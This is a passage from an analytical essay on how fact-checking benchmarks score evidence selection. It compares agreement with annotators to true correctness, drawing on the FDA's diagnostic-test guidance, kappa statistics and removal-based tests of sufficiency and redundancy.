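Other results in the paper slightly favour the more favourable explanation for WiCE. The search returned an average of 1.29 sentences, almost the same as the 1.31 in the smallest human groups. In the test of writing a claim from the evidence, word overlap was 0.289 for the search's groups and 0.294 for the smallest human groups. But these averages could be similar even if the search made opposite mistakes on different claims. Reading a sample of the returned groups would have given a better answer, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

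Some precision and recall scores in the table are lower than the exact match scores for the same method. Direct prompting on WiCE has an exact match of 0.456 but a precision of 0.176, and the search has an exact match of 0.640 but a recall of 0.423. This would be impossible if every column averaged the scores of the same claims, because an exact match has a precision and recall of 1.

Li and colleagues don't explain how they averaged, but the likeliest answer is that they pooled the pieces from all claims before computing precision and recall. Long answers then weigh more than short ones, which would account for the low precision of direct prompting. Pooling also gives a simple identity. The number of correct pieces equals precision times the number returned, and it also equals recall times the number in the human groups. Therefore:

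pieces returned / pieces in the human groups = recall / precision

For the search on SciFact, this ratio is 0.352 / 0.612, or 0.58. SciFact's rationales average only 1.07 sentences, and any answer the search returns has at least one. So if the counts were pooled, the search must have returned nothing for about four in ten of the samples with evidence. This can happen when the model judges no combination to be fully supporting. If Li and colleagues left these empty answers out of the exact-match column, which they label "precision", that would also explain how recall can fall below exact match.

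Surplus annotation explains little of the low recall on SciFact, because at most 6 percent of the rationales have more than one sentence. The low recall came mostly from searches that returned nothing, a wrong sentence, or a valid sentence that nobody had marked. On WiCE, where annotators marked larger groups of sentences, unneeded context in those groups could plausibly explain part of the low recall, along with dropped evidence and empty answers.

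### The assumptions behind the scores

Li and colleagues had to treat the annotations as correct to compute these scores. They state their assumptions openly, but most of those assumptions conflict with the paper's limitations section.

| Assumption in the experiment | What the limitations section concedes | Effect on the scores if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Every human group fully supports its claim | Marked evidence may be merely relevant | Insufficient answers can earn full marks |
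| Every human group is minimal | Annotators tend to select too much | Correct smaller answers lose recall and fail exact match |
| No unmarked sentence supports the claim | Annotators usually do not find every group | Valid alternatives lose precision and fail exact match |
| Every part of a human group partially supports the claim | Partial support is hard to define | Some examples used to test the support checker have the wrong label |

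Surplus pieces and missed groups in the human annotations make a good system look worse than it is, while insufficient groups make a poor system look better than it is. Without knowing how common each fault is, we cannot correct the scores or say whether they are too high or too low overall.

How doubtful each assumption is depends on the dataset. WiCE's workers judged whether the text supported each subclaim, and Li and colleagues kept only the fully supported ones, so sufficiency is fairly safe and minimality is the weaker assumption. SciFact's single-sentence rationales are almost automatically minimal, and the main risk is in unmarked sentences.

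The scores are also uncertain because Li and colleagues kept both groups as references when one annotated group of evidence sentences in WiCE contained another. A system therefore matches a reference exactly whether it returns the smaller group or the larger one, surplus included. For those claims, the measure cannot distinguish a minimal answer from a redundant one, which is the distinction the experiment was designed to test.

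At most 226 of the 268 SciFact samples can pair a supported claim with an abstract that supports it. The development set has 124 supported claims, and in the whole of SciFact only 102 abstracts with evidence are additional ones for a claim that already has one. The remaining samples presumably have no human evidence group to match, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they scored them. If they counted any answer on such a sample as wrong, the precision on SciFact depends partly on how often each method correctly returned nothing.

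The finding that direct prompting returned far too much evidence still holds despite this. But the difference between 0.568 and 0.570 on WiCE is about one claim in 528, so a single questionable annotation could reverse it.

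## What agreement with annotators can and cannot show

An answer key is a gold standard if every departure from it is an error. To meet that standard, evidence annotations would have to list every valid group of evidence for the claim, with no piece missing from a group and none unnecessary. They would also have to be right regardless of who made them. Each group would belong on the list because it settles the claim, and any competent person who checked it would find that it does.

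Some annotations meet all of these conditions. If one sentence in a list of 13 settles a claim and the other 12 are about something else, an annotator who marks that sentence has produced a perfect answer key for that claim. But benchmarks don't record which claims are this simple, and their scores average over all claims.

### Accuracy and agreement in medicine

Medicine has established terms for this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new diagnostic tests, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of study. If researchers compare a new test with the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, they can report the new test's accuracy, usually as sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition who test positive) and specificity (the share of patients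 without it who test negative). If they compare it with a lesser method, they calculate the figures the same way but should call them positive and negative percent agreement.

(The guidance uses "reference standard" for the trusted method and "non-reference standard" for the lesser one. Li and colleagues use "reference" in nearly the opposite sense, for something less than a gold standard.)

In one of FDA's examples, 51 of 220 patients have the condition. The new test is positive for 44 of those 51 and negative for 168 of the 169 without the condition, so its sensitivity is 86.3 percent and its specificity is 99.4 percent. Suppose instead that the 51 were only known to have tested positive on an older, fallible test. Then 86.3 percent would be the positive percent agreement, which doesn't show what share of sick patients the new test finds. Agreement would also depend on which test is the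 reference. The new test is positive for 44 of the older test's 51 positives, or 86.3 percent, while the older test is positive for 44 of the new test's 45, or 97.8 percent. Precision and recall swap in the same way if the model's selections are used as the reference instead of the annotators'.

The FDA warns that "two tests could agree and both be wrong". Agreement will also be poor if a new test is better than the old one, or if the new test is inaccurate and the old one is fairly accurate. According to the guidance, no statistical method can determine which has happened. Similarly, a developer whose model scores 60 percent against FEVER's annotators cannot tell from that score whether the model selects evidence better or worse than they do.

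The guidance also advises against re-examining only the cases where the two tests disagree to decide which was right, then recalculating. Doing so assumes that the tests were right wherever they agreed. To estimate accuracy, researchers also have to apply the trusted method to at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

Thorne and colleagues' review of predictions that FEVER had counted as wrong and Feng and colleagues' DocScope review have the same weakness. Both can expose gaps in the annotations, but neither can reveal a model's answer that matches a faulty annotation, because such an answer counts as correct and the reviewers don't check it.

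### The objection that people define what evidence is

In the medical case, the patient either has the disease or doesn't, whatever the tests indicate. The most serious objection to Li and colleagues is that no such independent fact determines what counts as evidence. If evidence is whatever would persuade a competent reader, then human judgement defines what is correct, and there is nothing further for annotators to miss. The benchmarks' definitions give this objection some support, since SciFact's relies on the reasonable judgement of a domain expert and FEVER's on that of an average person.

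Some researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, defend a similar view in the debate over whether language models can replace people in judging which documents are relevant to a query. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, maintain that human judgements are privileged because humans make them, and that "only humans can provide a gold standard for the evaluation of usefulness". Search systems exist to serve people, and a model has no task of its own for which a document could be useful. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had earlier presented both sides in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*. Clarke and Dietz sum up that paper's main worry as "LLMs are not people".

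Soboroff (2024) works at NIST, the US standards institute that runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, he also treats human performance as the ideal, but he concedes that the people who write TREC's answer keys make mistakes and that someone else looking for the same information would judge differently. He writes that any comparison with an answer key is a measurement against that key, "not with respect to the universe".

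I have little objection to the view that people set the standard for relevance, because if a page is useless to the person who searched for it, no other fact makes it useful.

 

When applied to evidence, however, this view confuses who decides whether a set of sentences settles a claim with whether an annotator's list contains every such set. We can leave the decision entirely to people and still find that the list is wrong. For example, one annotator marked only the opening sentence of George Washington's page. If shown the two later sentences about his army command and birth date, the same annotator would presumably agree that they also settle the claim, so the list was incomplete by the annotator's own standards. We can also test whether a marked sentence is redundant by hiding it and asking whether the rest is still enough. People can therefore check a selection for sufficiency and redundancy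 after it is made, and their findings may contradict the person who made it.

The disagreements in FEVEROUS support this reply. When two annotators reached opposite verdicts, Aly and colleagues found four causes: miscounting cells in large tables, overlooking a refutable detail in a long claim, failing to find a relevant page, and accidental slips. Each is a mistake that the other annotator could have pointed out, not a difference of opinion about what evidence is.

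Clarke and Dietz could accept all of this, because they object to replacing people with models and do not claim that any one person's judgements are complete. TREC's answer keys come from pooling, which leaves most documents unjudged.

Checking whether selected evidence is sufficient still requires human judgement, but people only have to recognise evidence, not find it. This helps because FEVER's annotators were much better at recognising evidence than at finding all of it. Where competent readers disagree about sufficiency, however, a check only reproduces the disagreement. For example, whether a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer refutes the claim that she is Canadian depends on the benchmark's rule, and no selection is right independently of that rule. Confirming that one group of evidence is valid is also much easier than establishing that a list of groups is complete, which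 requires judging every combination of candidates.

Some tasks define evidence by what persuades the annotator. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) asked people to annotate a dataset of Czech and Slovak claims by highlighting the minimal portion of text that supports or refutes the claim, and also the part that "most convinces you". The objection succeeds for the second part of that instruction, because nobody else can correct an annotator about which passage convinced them most.

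### Four outcomes and one score

If correctness is separate from agreement, a model's answer can have four outcomes:

| | The evidence is correct | The evidence is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the annotation | Model and annotator are both right | Model and annotator share a mistake |
| It differs from the annotation | The model found a valid alternative or left out a surplus piece | The model chose badly |

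An exact-match score adds up each row, so it gives full credit for shared mistakes and none for valid alternatives. The share of correct answers is

correct = matching − matching but incorrect + differing but correct

Suppose two models each match the annotations on 70 of 100 claims. Two of the first model's matches are mistakes it shares with the annotators, and 20 of its other answers are valid alternatives, so it is correct on 88 claims. The second model has 20 shared mistakes and two valid alternatives, so it is correct on 52. To tell the models apart, we would have to check a random sample of each model's matching answers as well as a sample of those that differ, as the FDA recommends for diagnostic tests.

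An experiment on SciFact shows how a benchmark can penalise the more careful model. *MULTIVERS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that reads a claim together with a whole abstract, then predicts the verdict and the evidence sentences. An annotator examined the marked evidence for 128 claim-abstract pairs. The marked sentences justified the verdict on their own in 82 pairs, but needed context from the rest of the abstract in the other 46. SciFact's rules allow this, since they let the expert read the sentences in context, but a model that returned exactly the marked sentences for those 46 pairs would give a reader without the abstract too little evidence to justify the verdict.

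Wadden and colleagues compared versions of the system on these pairs. One was trained to give verdicts from whole abstracts but was tested only on the sentences it had selected. On the 46 pairs that depend on context, it found only 13 percent of the verdicts because it often classified the sentences as insufficient, which Wadden and colleagues say was correct. Another version, trained on the marked sentences alone, found 61 percent. They conclude that it had in effect learned to give verdicts on insufficient evidence. The first version scored an F1 of 23.1 on these pairs, and the second scored 70.0. These scores measure verdicts, not sentence selection, but they come from the same confusion between matching the answer key and being justified by the evidence.

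### Agreement beyond chance

Before comparing models with people, we need to know how well people agree with one another. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading because most candidate sentences are not evidence. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences and each marks ten as evidence, with five in common. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 90 percent, although each marked only half of the sentences the other did.

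*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator marked ten sentences at random, both would mark a given sentence 1 percent of the time and both would leave it unmarked 81 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. When both annotators mark the same fraction *m* of the sentences, and a fraction *f* of the sentences each one marks are also marked by the other, kappa simplifies to (*f* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

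For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues had 232 claim-abstract pairs annotated a second time. Kappa was 0.75 for the verdict and 0.71 for whether each sentence belonged to a rationale. If each annotator had marked a tenth of the sentences, a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they shared about 74 percent of their marked sentences. This is good agreement for a task of this kind, but about a quarter of each annotator's evidence is unmatched. The sentence-level kappa also treats each sentence separately, so it ignores which sentences belong to the same rationale. That matters little in SciFact, where most rationales are one sentence, but it would matter more in a benchmark with longer rationales.

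In FEVEROUS, kappa for the verdict was 0.65, but agreement rose to 0.92 on claims where the annotators had chosen identical evidence. Aly and colleagues infer that most disagreement about verdicts comes from the choice of evidence. They also found that in a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one had answered "not enough information", which is the verdict for only 5 percent of the dataset. This fits their explanation, since one annotator had probably found evidence that the other missed. However, annotators are more likely to choose identical evidence for easy claims, where they would agree on the verdict more often anyway. The difference between 0.65 and 0.92 therefore probably overstates the effect of the evidence.

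Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from a shared habit. If two annotators follow FEVER's instruction to tick only the first film in Akshay Kumar's filmography, their kappa is perfect, and both have left out the same 30 or so sentences. A high kappa makes annotations a more trustworthy record of what people select under given instructions, but it is not evidence that the selections are complete.

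### When models agree with people more than people do

Researchers often use agreement between people as an upper limit on what a system can achieve. In the MultiVerS paper, Wadden and colleagues had two annotators work independently on 151 claim-evidence pairs from SciFact. They scored the second annotator's answers against the first's, as they would score a system's. They also scored three trained systems, giving each the relevant abstracts.

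| | F1 for verdicts on abstracts | F1 for evidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| VERT5ERINI | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| ParagraphJoint | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| MultiVerS | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| Second annotator | 89.1 | 67.4 |

Two of the three systems exceeded the human score on sentences, but none did on verdicts. Wadden and colleagues conclude that experts tend to agree on how an abstract relates to a claim but may disagree about which sentences contain the best evidence.

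MultiVerS's score does not show that it selects evidence better than an expert. Suppose that two sentences, a and b, settle a claim equally well, and that 70 percent of annotators mark a while 30 percent mark b. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a system that always returns sentence a agrees with a random annotator 70 percent of the time. The system scores 12 points higher than the humans because it has learned the more popular choice, without being any better at finding evidence. The systems in this comparison had trained on other SciFact annotations, so they could have learned such preferences.

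A system with better judgement than the annotators would get no credit for it. Soboroff proves a simple version of this for search. No ranking can score higher than one that places every document the annotators marked relevant ahead of all the others. A system that finds relevant documents the annotators missed must therefore score below one that reproduces their judgements, including the omissions. Soboroff describes "super-human" benchmark scores as measurement error.

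In the SciFact comparison, MultiVerS scored 75 out of a possible 100, and the second annotator scored 67.4. MultiVerS therefore agreed more closely with the first annotator, but we can't tell from the scores whether it chose better evidence or more typical evidence. Soboroff allows that some tests can reveal superhuman ability, such as a standardised exam on which the people being tested did not write the answers. In those cases, there are independent grounds for thinking that the answers are right. Faggioli and colleagues had already asked how anyone would detect that automatic judgements had become better than human ones.

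The Czech and Slovak study found the same pattern with language models. Jarolím and colleagues collected 186 pairs of claim and text, and two people from a pool of eight highlighted the evidence in each. The researchers matched the highlighted passages to maximise their overlap in words, ignoring common words such as "and", and averaged the F1 scores of the matched passages. The two people's agreement averaged 48 out of 100. Two mid-sized open models, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, scored 56 and 55 against one of the two sets of annotations. In slides about the study, Jarolím and colleagues add that human agreement was still higher than most of the models' scores.

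The lead of seven or eight points deserves little weight for two reasons. First, the models had to copy passages exactly, and the scores leave out every text for which a model failed to do so. The worst model failed on 61.8 percent of the texts. Jarolím and colleagues warn that leaving these out may remove the harder texts and inflate the scores. Second, the human annotators had used two highlighting tools, and every model agreed more with the annotations from one tool than with those from the other. The scores therefore partly measure the style of highlighting that a tool encourages.

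The matching method also doesn't penalise a model for selecting a different number of passages than the annotators did. This is reasonable when the instructions don't require all the evidence. But if a claim needs two passages and a model returns only one, the omission doesn't seem to lower its score, so a high score doesn't imply that the evidence is sufficient.

Jarolím and colleagues report that scores stopped improving beyond medium-sized models, and that the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 did no better than much smaller ones. Larger models may be no better at this task. But two human annotators score only 48 against each other, so the models' scores may level off because the annotations are inconsistent, even if the models' selections continue to improve.

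### High overlap and wrong verdicts in MiniVer-V

MiniVer-V reports some of the highest agreement between a model and people on evidence, and it illustrates most of these difficulties. Chen and colleagues had three annotators independently select the smallest sufficient set of evidence for each of the 195 videos, and kept the pieces that at least two chose. They compared these sets with those from a version of their greedy method that answers "insufficient" if it runs out of candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 made the judgements.

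The model's and annotators' evidence sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.882, which is the number of shared pieces of evidence divided by the number of pieces in either set. The sets were identical for 140 of the 195 videos (71.8 percent), but the model's verdicts were correct for only 54.4 percent, leaving 89 wrong. The 140 identical sets and 89 wrong verdicts add up to 34 more than the number of videos, so for at least 34 videos the model selected exactly the evidence the annotators did and still reached the wrong verdict.

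The high overlap didn't guarantee a correct verdict, but this does not prove that the selections were bad. When the model received nearly all the evidence, an average of 27.7 pieces per video, its accuracy was only 56.9 percent. Most of its errors may therefore come from misreading the evidence or from lacking evidence that nobody had collected.

For some videos, the model and the annotators may have agreed on sets of evidence that could not show whether the claim was true. The correct verdict for 59 videos was "insufficient", which means that no group of the available evidence was enough for a confident conclusion. The annotators still had to select the smallest set that justified the verdict, and their sets for these videos averaged 4.58 pieces, more than for supported or refuted claims. It is hard to see how four or five pieces could show that the other twenty-odd contain no answer. In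 36 of the 59 cases, the model declared a small set sufficient and gave a firm verdict. Wherever its set matched the human one, the match was scored as a success, although the model had selected the set for the wrong reason.

The human evidence sets are also a weak basis for an independent comparison. According to the paper's ethics statement, the three authors produced all the annotations, so the people who designed the method also selected the evidence they tested it against. They saw the correct verdict before choosing, while the model had to work it out. Knowing the verdict makes it easier to pick out the pieces that point to it and to feel that few are needed. The kappa of 0.82 that Chen and colleagues report measures agreement on the verdicts, not on the evidence sets.

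The sizes of the human sets are another reason for doubt. The number of sets falls steadily with size, from 31 with four pieces of evidence to two with nine, but 15 sets have exactly ten pieces and none has more. Ten is also the maximum size of the pool from which the model selects, whereas the annotators saw all the evidence, up to 91 pieces for one video. The annotation tool may have had a limit of ten that the paper doesn't mention. Or the annotators may have worked from the model's pool or seen its output, which would make the agreement partly circular. The FDA warns that a benchmark that incorporates the results of a new test tends to overestimate agreement with that test.

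The human sets were smaller than the model's, averaging 3.74 pieces against 4.46, which is the reverse of what Li and colleagues would predict. For 92.8 percent of the videos, the model's set contained the whole human set, and for 21 percent it also contained extra pieces. The instruction to find the smallest set, the majority vote and the annotators' knowledge of the verdict could each have made the human sets smaller. As with overlapping annotations in FEVEROUS, the sizes alone don't show who was right.

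### Finding gross failures and ranking systems

Agreement is still useful for detecting systems that select very badly. In the Czech and Slovak study, simple baselines, such as marking any words that the text shares with the claim, all scored below 18, while agreement between two people scored 48. Annotators could not plausibly have missed enough alternatives to explain that gap. Direct prompting failed just as clearly on WiCE, where its answers were much too long. Such conclusions are safer when systems choose from a short list of candidates than when they search all of Wikipedia, where annotators could have missed much more.

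Agreement may also be good enough to rank systems, even if the scores are wrong, as long as errors in the annotations affect all systems about equally. Suppose one system is correct on 90 of 100 claims and another on 80, and that annotators failed to record 20 percent of each system's correct answers. The scores fall to 72 and 64, but the better system is still ahead. Now suppose the better system finds more of the less obvious evidence, so that annotators failed to record 30 percent of its correct answers but only 10 percent of the other's. The scores are then 63 and 72, and the order is reversed.

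Retrieval researchers have tested this by changing the assessors and checking whether the systems' ranking changes. The best-known result is from Ellen Voorhees. According to Soboroff, she showed in 1998 that people disagree about relevance, but that their disagreements did not affect the relative order of systems at TREC. Surprised by this, Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the judgements with random selections from the pool of retrieved documents. The best systems then looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that random selection from the pool favours documents that many systems retrieve, so it measures popularity. The best systems did badly because they found relevant documents that the others missed. A benchmark whose annotators record only the obvious evidence could penalise good systems for the same reason, though much less severely.

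More recent studies replace the human assessors with a language model. Researchers usually use *Kendall's tau* to measure how well two rankings of systems agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Clarke and Dietz re-examined a comparison of 75 systems from TREC 2024, where the rankings from human and automatic judgements had a tau of 0.89, which means they disagreed on about one pair in 18. But some of the systems were so weak that any method would have put them last. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, a disagreement on about one pair in four. The system that ranked first under automatic judgements ranked fifth under human ones. People had judged only 27 queries, so some of these differences could be noise.

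Clarke and Dietz also tested what happens when systems optimise for the assessor, by simulating a competition in which every system used the automatic judge's ratings to reorder its results. Tau between the human and automatic rankings fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, and among the top five it was −0.40, so the two rankings disagreed on most pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on the automatic judge's ratings but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ratings. The risk is milder with human annotations, but a system trained on selections by the same annotators can still rise in the ranking by learning their preferences, as in the example of the two equally good sentences.

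Agreement also depends on the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier studies of Brazilian Portuguese collections in which model-made judgements largely preserved the order of systems under two measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, but not under precision and recall for the first ten results. Precision and recall are also the usual measures for evidence sentences, so the reassuring results for search may not carry over.

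These results may also apply less well to evidence. A search query often has many relevant documents, so one wrong judgement changes a system's score only slightly, whereas a claim usually has only one or two annotated groups of evidence, so a missing group can lower a score from full marks to zero. Benchmarks with thousands of claims average out random errors, but not a systematic preference for one type of evidence.

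Researchers could use the FEVEROUS claims with more than one annotator to test directly whether evidence rankings are stable, by scoring the same systems against each annotator's selections. If the order of two systems changes with the annotator, their scores are no basis for choosing between them. If the order stays the same, it doesn't depend on which annotator's selections are in the dataset, but it could still reflect a preference that all the annotators share, such as marking the first sentence on the page that settles the claim.

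## Checking evidence without relying on annotators' selections

An evaluator can test whether evidence has the properties it should have, regardless of who selected it, instead of comparing selections with one another. A person or model still has to judge whether the evidence provides support, but can do so without a list of right answers.

### Testing by removing evidence

To test sufficiency, a support checker, either a person or a language model, sees the claim and only the selected pieces, and judges whether they settle the claim. To test redundancy, the checker repeats this judgment, leaving out a different single piece each time.

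Suppose a system retrieves three sentences for the claim about the Rodney King riots. Sentence r places the riots in Los Angeles County. Sentences p and q, from different pages, both describe that county as the most populous in the United States.

| What the checker receives | Does it settle the claim? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| r, p, q | yes | the selection is sufficient |
| p, q | no | r is necessary |
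| r, q | yes | p can go |
| r, p | yes | q can go |
| r | no | p and q cannot both go |

If we deleted every piece that looked unnecessary in this test, only r would remain, and r does not settle the claim. We have to leave each deleted piece out while testing the rest, as greedy pruning does. The result may still not be the smallest group that settles the claim.

These tests treat a valid alternative set of evidence the same as the set an annotator marked, and they show which pieces are unnecessary. But every mistake by the checker becomes a mistake in the score.

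*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on the answer keys of benchmarks for company search systems. Claude Opus 5 was given each question with only the "gold" evidence, which counted as sufficient if the model answered correctly. For the three human reference sets, the evidence was sufficient for 61% of questions in TechQA (IBM support notes), 64% in EnterpriseRAG-Bench (internal company documents) and 90% in RepLiQA (fictional documents). In the first two, a strong model therefore failed more than a third of the questions even with all the evidence in the answer key. Some of those failures may be due to the model rather than the evidence, and the tests used questions rather than claims, so the results are of little use for judging FEVER or WiCE.

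A model that can answer from memory will pass this test whatever evidence it receives. Sharma and colleagues also replaced the gold evidence with the three unmarked passages that shared the most words with it. On the human sets, the model then got wrong 96 to 100 percent of the questions it had answered correctly from the gold evidence. So it was rarely answering from memory, and those three passages rarely contained an alternative that annotators had missed. This is only modest evidence against the first premise of Li and colleagues, because alternatives in different words could still be elsewhere in the collection.

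Sharma and colleagues define necessity as the share of gold pieces whose removal makes the model's answer wrong. It was 0.64 for the human evidence in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, so about 36 percent of the pieces could be removed individually without making the answer wrong. The surplus may be smaller. In the riots example, two of the three sentences can be removed individually, but only one is surplus. The human sets for TechQA and RepLiQA have one piece per question, so the test is uninformative for them. An automatically generated set of questions about legal documents had a sufficiency of 0.95 but a necessity of only 0.24, as we would expect if its answer key included far too much.

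Removing text can also make a system less accurate simply because it has less to work with. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions from a graph of linked information, describes a control for this. One run removes everything the system cited for a question, and another removes the same number of items that it could plausibly have retrieved but did not cite. Any difference in accuracy between the two runs then comes from what the cited items contained. However, if an uncited duplicate of a cited item remains in the graph, the system can answer from the duplicate, which makes a good citation look unnecessary.

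*CiteEval* (2025) uses the same ideas in a rating scheme for citations. Raters can delete a relevant citation because the others provide enough support, or add one to fill a gap. This addresses both over-selection and insufficient evidence without a reference list, but raters who need different amounts of evidence to be convinced will make different edits.

### Human rationales as the test subject

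Researchers applied model-based tests to human selections well before current language models. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) noted that their field evaluated explanations inconsistently. Some studies compared a model's rationale (the part of the text it relied on) with a human one, which they treated as the gold standard. Others measured how the rationale affected a model's prediction. As far as Carton and colleagues knew, nobody had systematically tested human rationales in the second way.

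Let p(full) be the probability that a model gives its own prediction when it reads the whole text. The two measures are:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(everything except the rationale))

A good rationale should score high on both. Comprehensiveness is low if the model can reach the same prediction from the text annotators left unmarked, so it is a rough test for evidence they missed.

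Carton and colleagues used six datasets: FEVER, a reading comprehension test, pairs of short sentences that agree or conflict, Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks, and two collections of film reviews. Human rationales did not necessarily score well. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four types of model, their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Their sufficiency depended heavily on the model, and in five of the six datasets it was lower with RoBERTa than with much simpler models.

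One claim in FEVER is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotated sentence gives the release date but refers to the album only as "It". The sentence's sufficiency was 0.005, and Carton and colleagues classify this as a human failure. That seems harsh, because FEVER's annotators could use the page title to work out what "It" was. In another example, a man sits on a couch and the claim is that he is lying down on it. The annotator highlighted the contradictory words, "sits" and "laying", but sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues blame this low score on the model's failure to learn that the two words conflict.

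A model's default answer distorts the scores too. Suppose it gives "supported" a probability of 0.95 with the full text, 0.90 with the rationale alone and 0.85 with no text at all. The rationale's sufficiency is 0.95, which looks excellent until we notice that an empty rationale gets 0.90. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale the measure so that an empty rationale scores 0:

(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

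In FEVER, removing the human evidence seemed to matter much more for refuted claims than for supported ones. After a similar correction to comprehensiveness, the two kinds of claims had about the same scores, so the difference had come from the model's bias.

This shows that a selection can serve as the gold standard and still fail a test of the properties people want from it. It doesn't show that the annotators chose badly. FEVER's rationales, for instance, were never expected to include all the relevant text.

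Carton and colleagues also tried training models on rationales alone, so that short inputs would not confuse the models. For claim verification, this could teach the model to accept insufficient evidence, a risk seen in the MultiVerS experiment. Sharma and colleagues later also removed text, but they checked whether a much stronger model still answered correctly, not how much its probability changed.

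### How good the support checker is

Li and colleagues' search relies on a support checker at every step, and they tested it separately. The results for each label were:

| Dataset | True label | Examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | full support | 1,139 | 0.891 | 0.790 | 0.838 |
| WiCE | partial support | 322 | 0.373 | 0.612 | 0.464 |
| WiCE | no support | 794 | 0.960 | 0.866 | 0.911 |
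| SciFact | full support | 216 | 0.833 | 0.741 | 0.784 |
| SciFact | partial support | 42 | 0.077 | 0.095 | 0.085 |
| SciFact | no support | 204 | 0.794 | 0.848 | 0.820 |

Li and colleagues consider the results for full support and no support satisfactory. They attribute the poor results for partial support to the label's vague definition and, presumably, to a lack of such examples in the model's training.

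Another possible explanation for the SciFact result is that annotators selected more evidence than the claim needed, though this is an inference and not something the paper proposes. The 42 partial examples are subsets of human evidence groups, chosen on the assumption that part of a group can support only part of the claim. Suppose an annotator marked sentences a and d, but a alone settles the claim and d is only context. The checker would be right to label {a} as full support and {d} as no support, but the test would count both answers as errors. A recall of 0.095 means that the checker agreed with the assumed label on four of the 42 subsets. Any of the other 38 disagreements could have come from over-selection by annotators or from an ordinary mistake by the model.

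Reading the examples would settle this quickly. The smallest group that has such subsets is a pair, which has two, so if Li and colleagues used every subset, the 42 came from at most 21 groups.

This explanation doesn't apply to WiCE, where the partial examples were sentences that annotators had marked for partially supported claims. The F1 of 0.464 is still poor, which suggests that the vague label is at least part of the problem.

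The errors on full support matter more for evaluation. The checker rejected 21 percent of the annotators' sentence groups in WiCE and 26 percent of those in SciFact, although some of these groups may have been insufficient. Each example of no support consisted of one to three unmarked sentences chosen at random. Most were probably easy to reject, so the high scores on that label don't show how the checker handles a selection that lacks one important detail.

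A search also makes the checker's errors more harmful. A typical WiCE claim has 861 possible pairs, so a checker that wrongly accepted 1 percent of insufficient pairs would accept about nine. The pruning rules reduce the number of pairs the search tries, but the search still keeps whatever the checker rates highest, even when the rating is wrong. If the same checker then graded the result, it would repeat its own mistakes. A different checker should grade it, just as Sharma and colleagues used one company's model to write their questions and another's to test the evidence.

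### Validating a checker on the annotations it would replace

Developers need examples with known answers to measure how often a checker is wrong, and these examples usually come from human annotations. This is circular if the checker is meant to avoid relying on those annotations. When the checker rejects a human evidence group, either it made a mistake or the annotator marked too little, but the validation score counts both as the checker's error. Tuning the checker until it accepts every human group would train it to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

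*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) uses an entailment model to test whether the evidence a system cites for each "supported" verdict entails the claim. The share of these verdicts that pass is the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP). Gemma2-9B, a small open model prompted to give a verdict and cite its evidence, was correct on 88.7 percent of its FEVER verdicts, but its WSP was 49.7 percent. Many correct verdicts apparently rested on text that did not establish the claim.

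The entailment model was validated on 2,036 "supported" answers from FEVER and SciFact, with the annotators' own sentence as the evidence. The evidence counted as adequate if the benchmark's verdict was also "supported". The entailment model scored a random adequate case higher than a random inadequate one 92 percent of the time. The evidence was adequate in 97.8 percent of the cases it accepted, compared with 76 percent of all cases.

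This is a good result, but the validation tests an easier task than the one Dey and Collomosse set out to do, which is to detect true claims with inadequate evidence. Their validation set contains no recognised example of such a claim, because they count the annotated sentence as adequate evidence for every supported claim. The "inadequate" cases are instead claims not labelled as supported in the benchmark. A checker could separate these two groups well and still miss a citation that leaves out one necessary fact. Dey and Collomosse acknowledge that the comparison covers only clean evidence, and say that the appropriate next step is an expert audit of noisy retrieved documents.

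The entailment model also accepted only 79 percent of the evidence that counted as adequate, along with 5.6 percent of the rest. With 76 percent of cases adequate, it would report

0.76 × 0.79 + 0.24 × 0.056 = 0.61

So even if all the human labels were right, a true share of 76 percent would give a WSP of 61 percent. Gemma's 49.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of its citations were bad. Dey and Collomosse recommend WSP for comparing systems under the same checker, not as an absolute measure.

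When the scoring was repeated with a second entailment model, MiniCheck, the two models ranked 32 sets of results similarly, with a correlation of 0.89, but their scores could differ considerably. For one system on FEVER, WSP was 75.5 percent with the first model and 62.5 percent with MiniCheck. As Dey and Collomosse point out, both models learned from similar entailment tasks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

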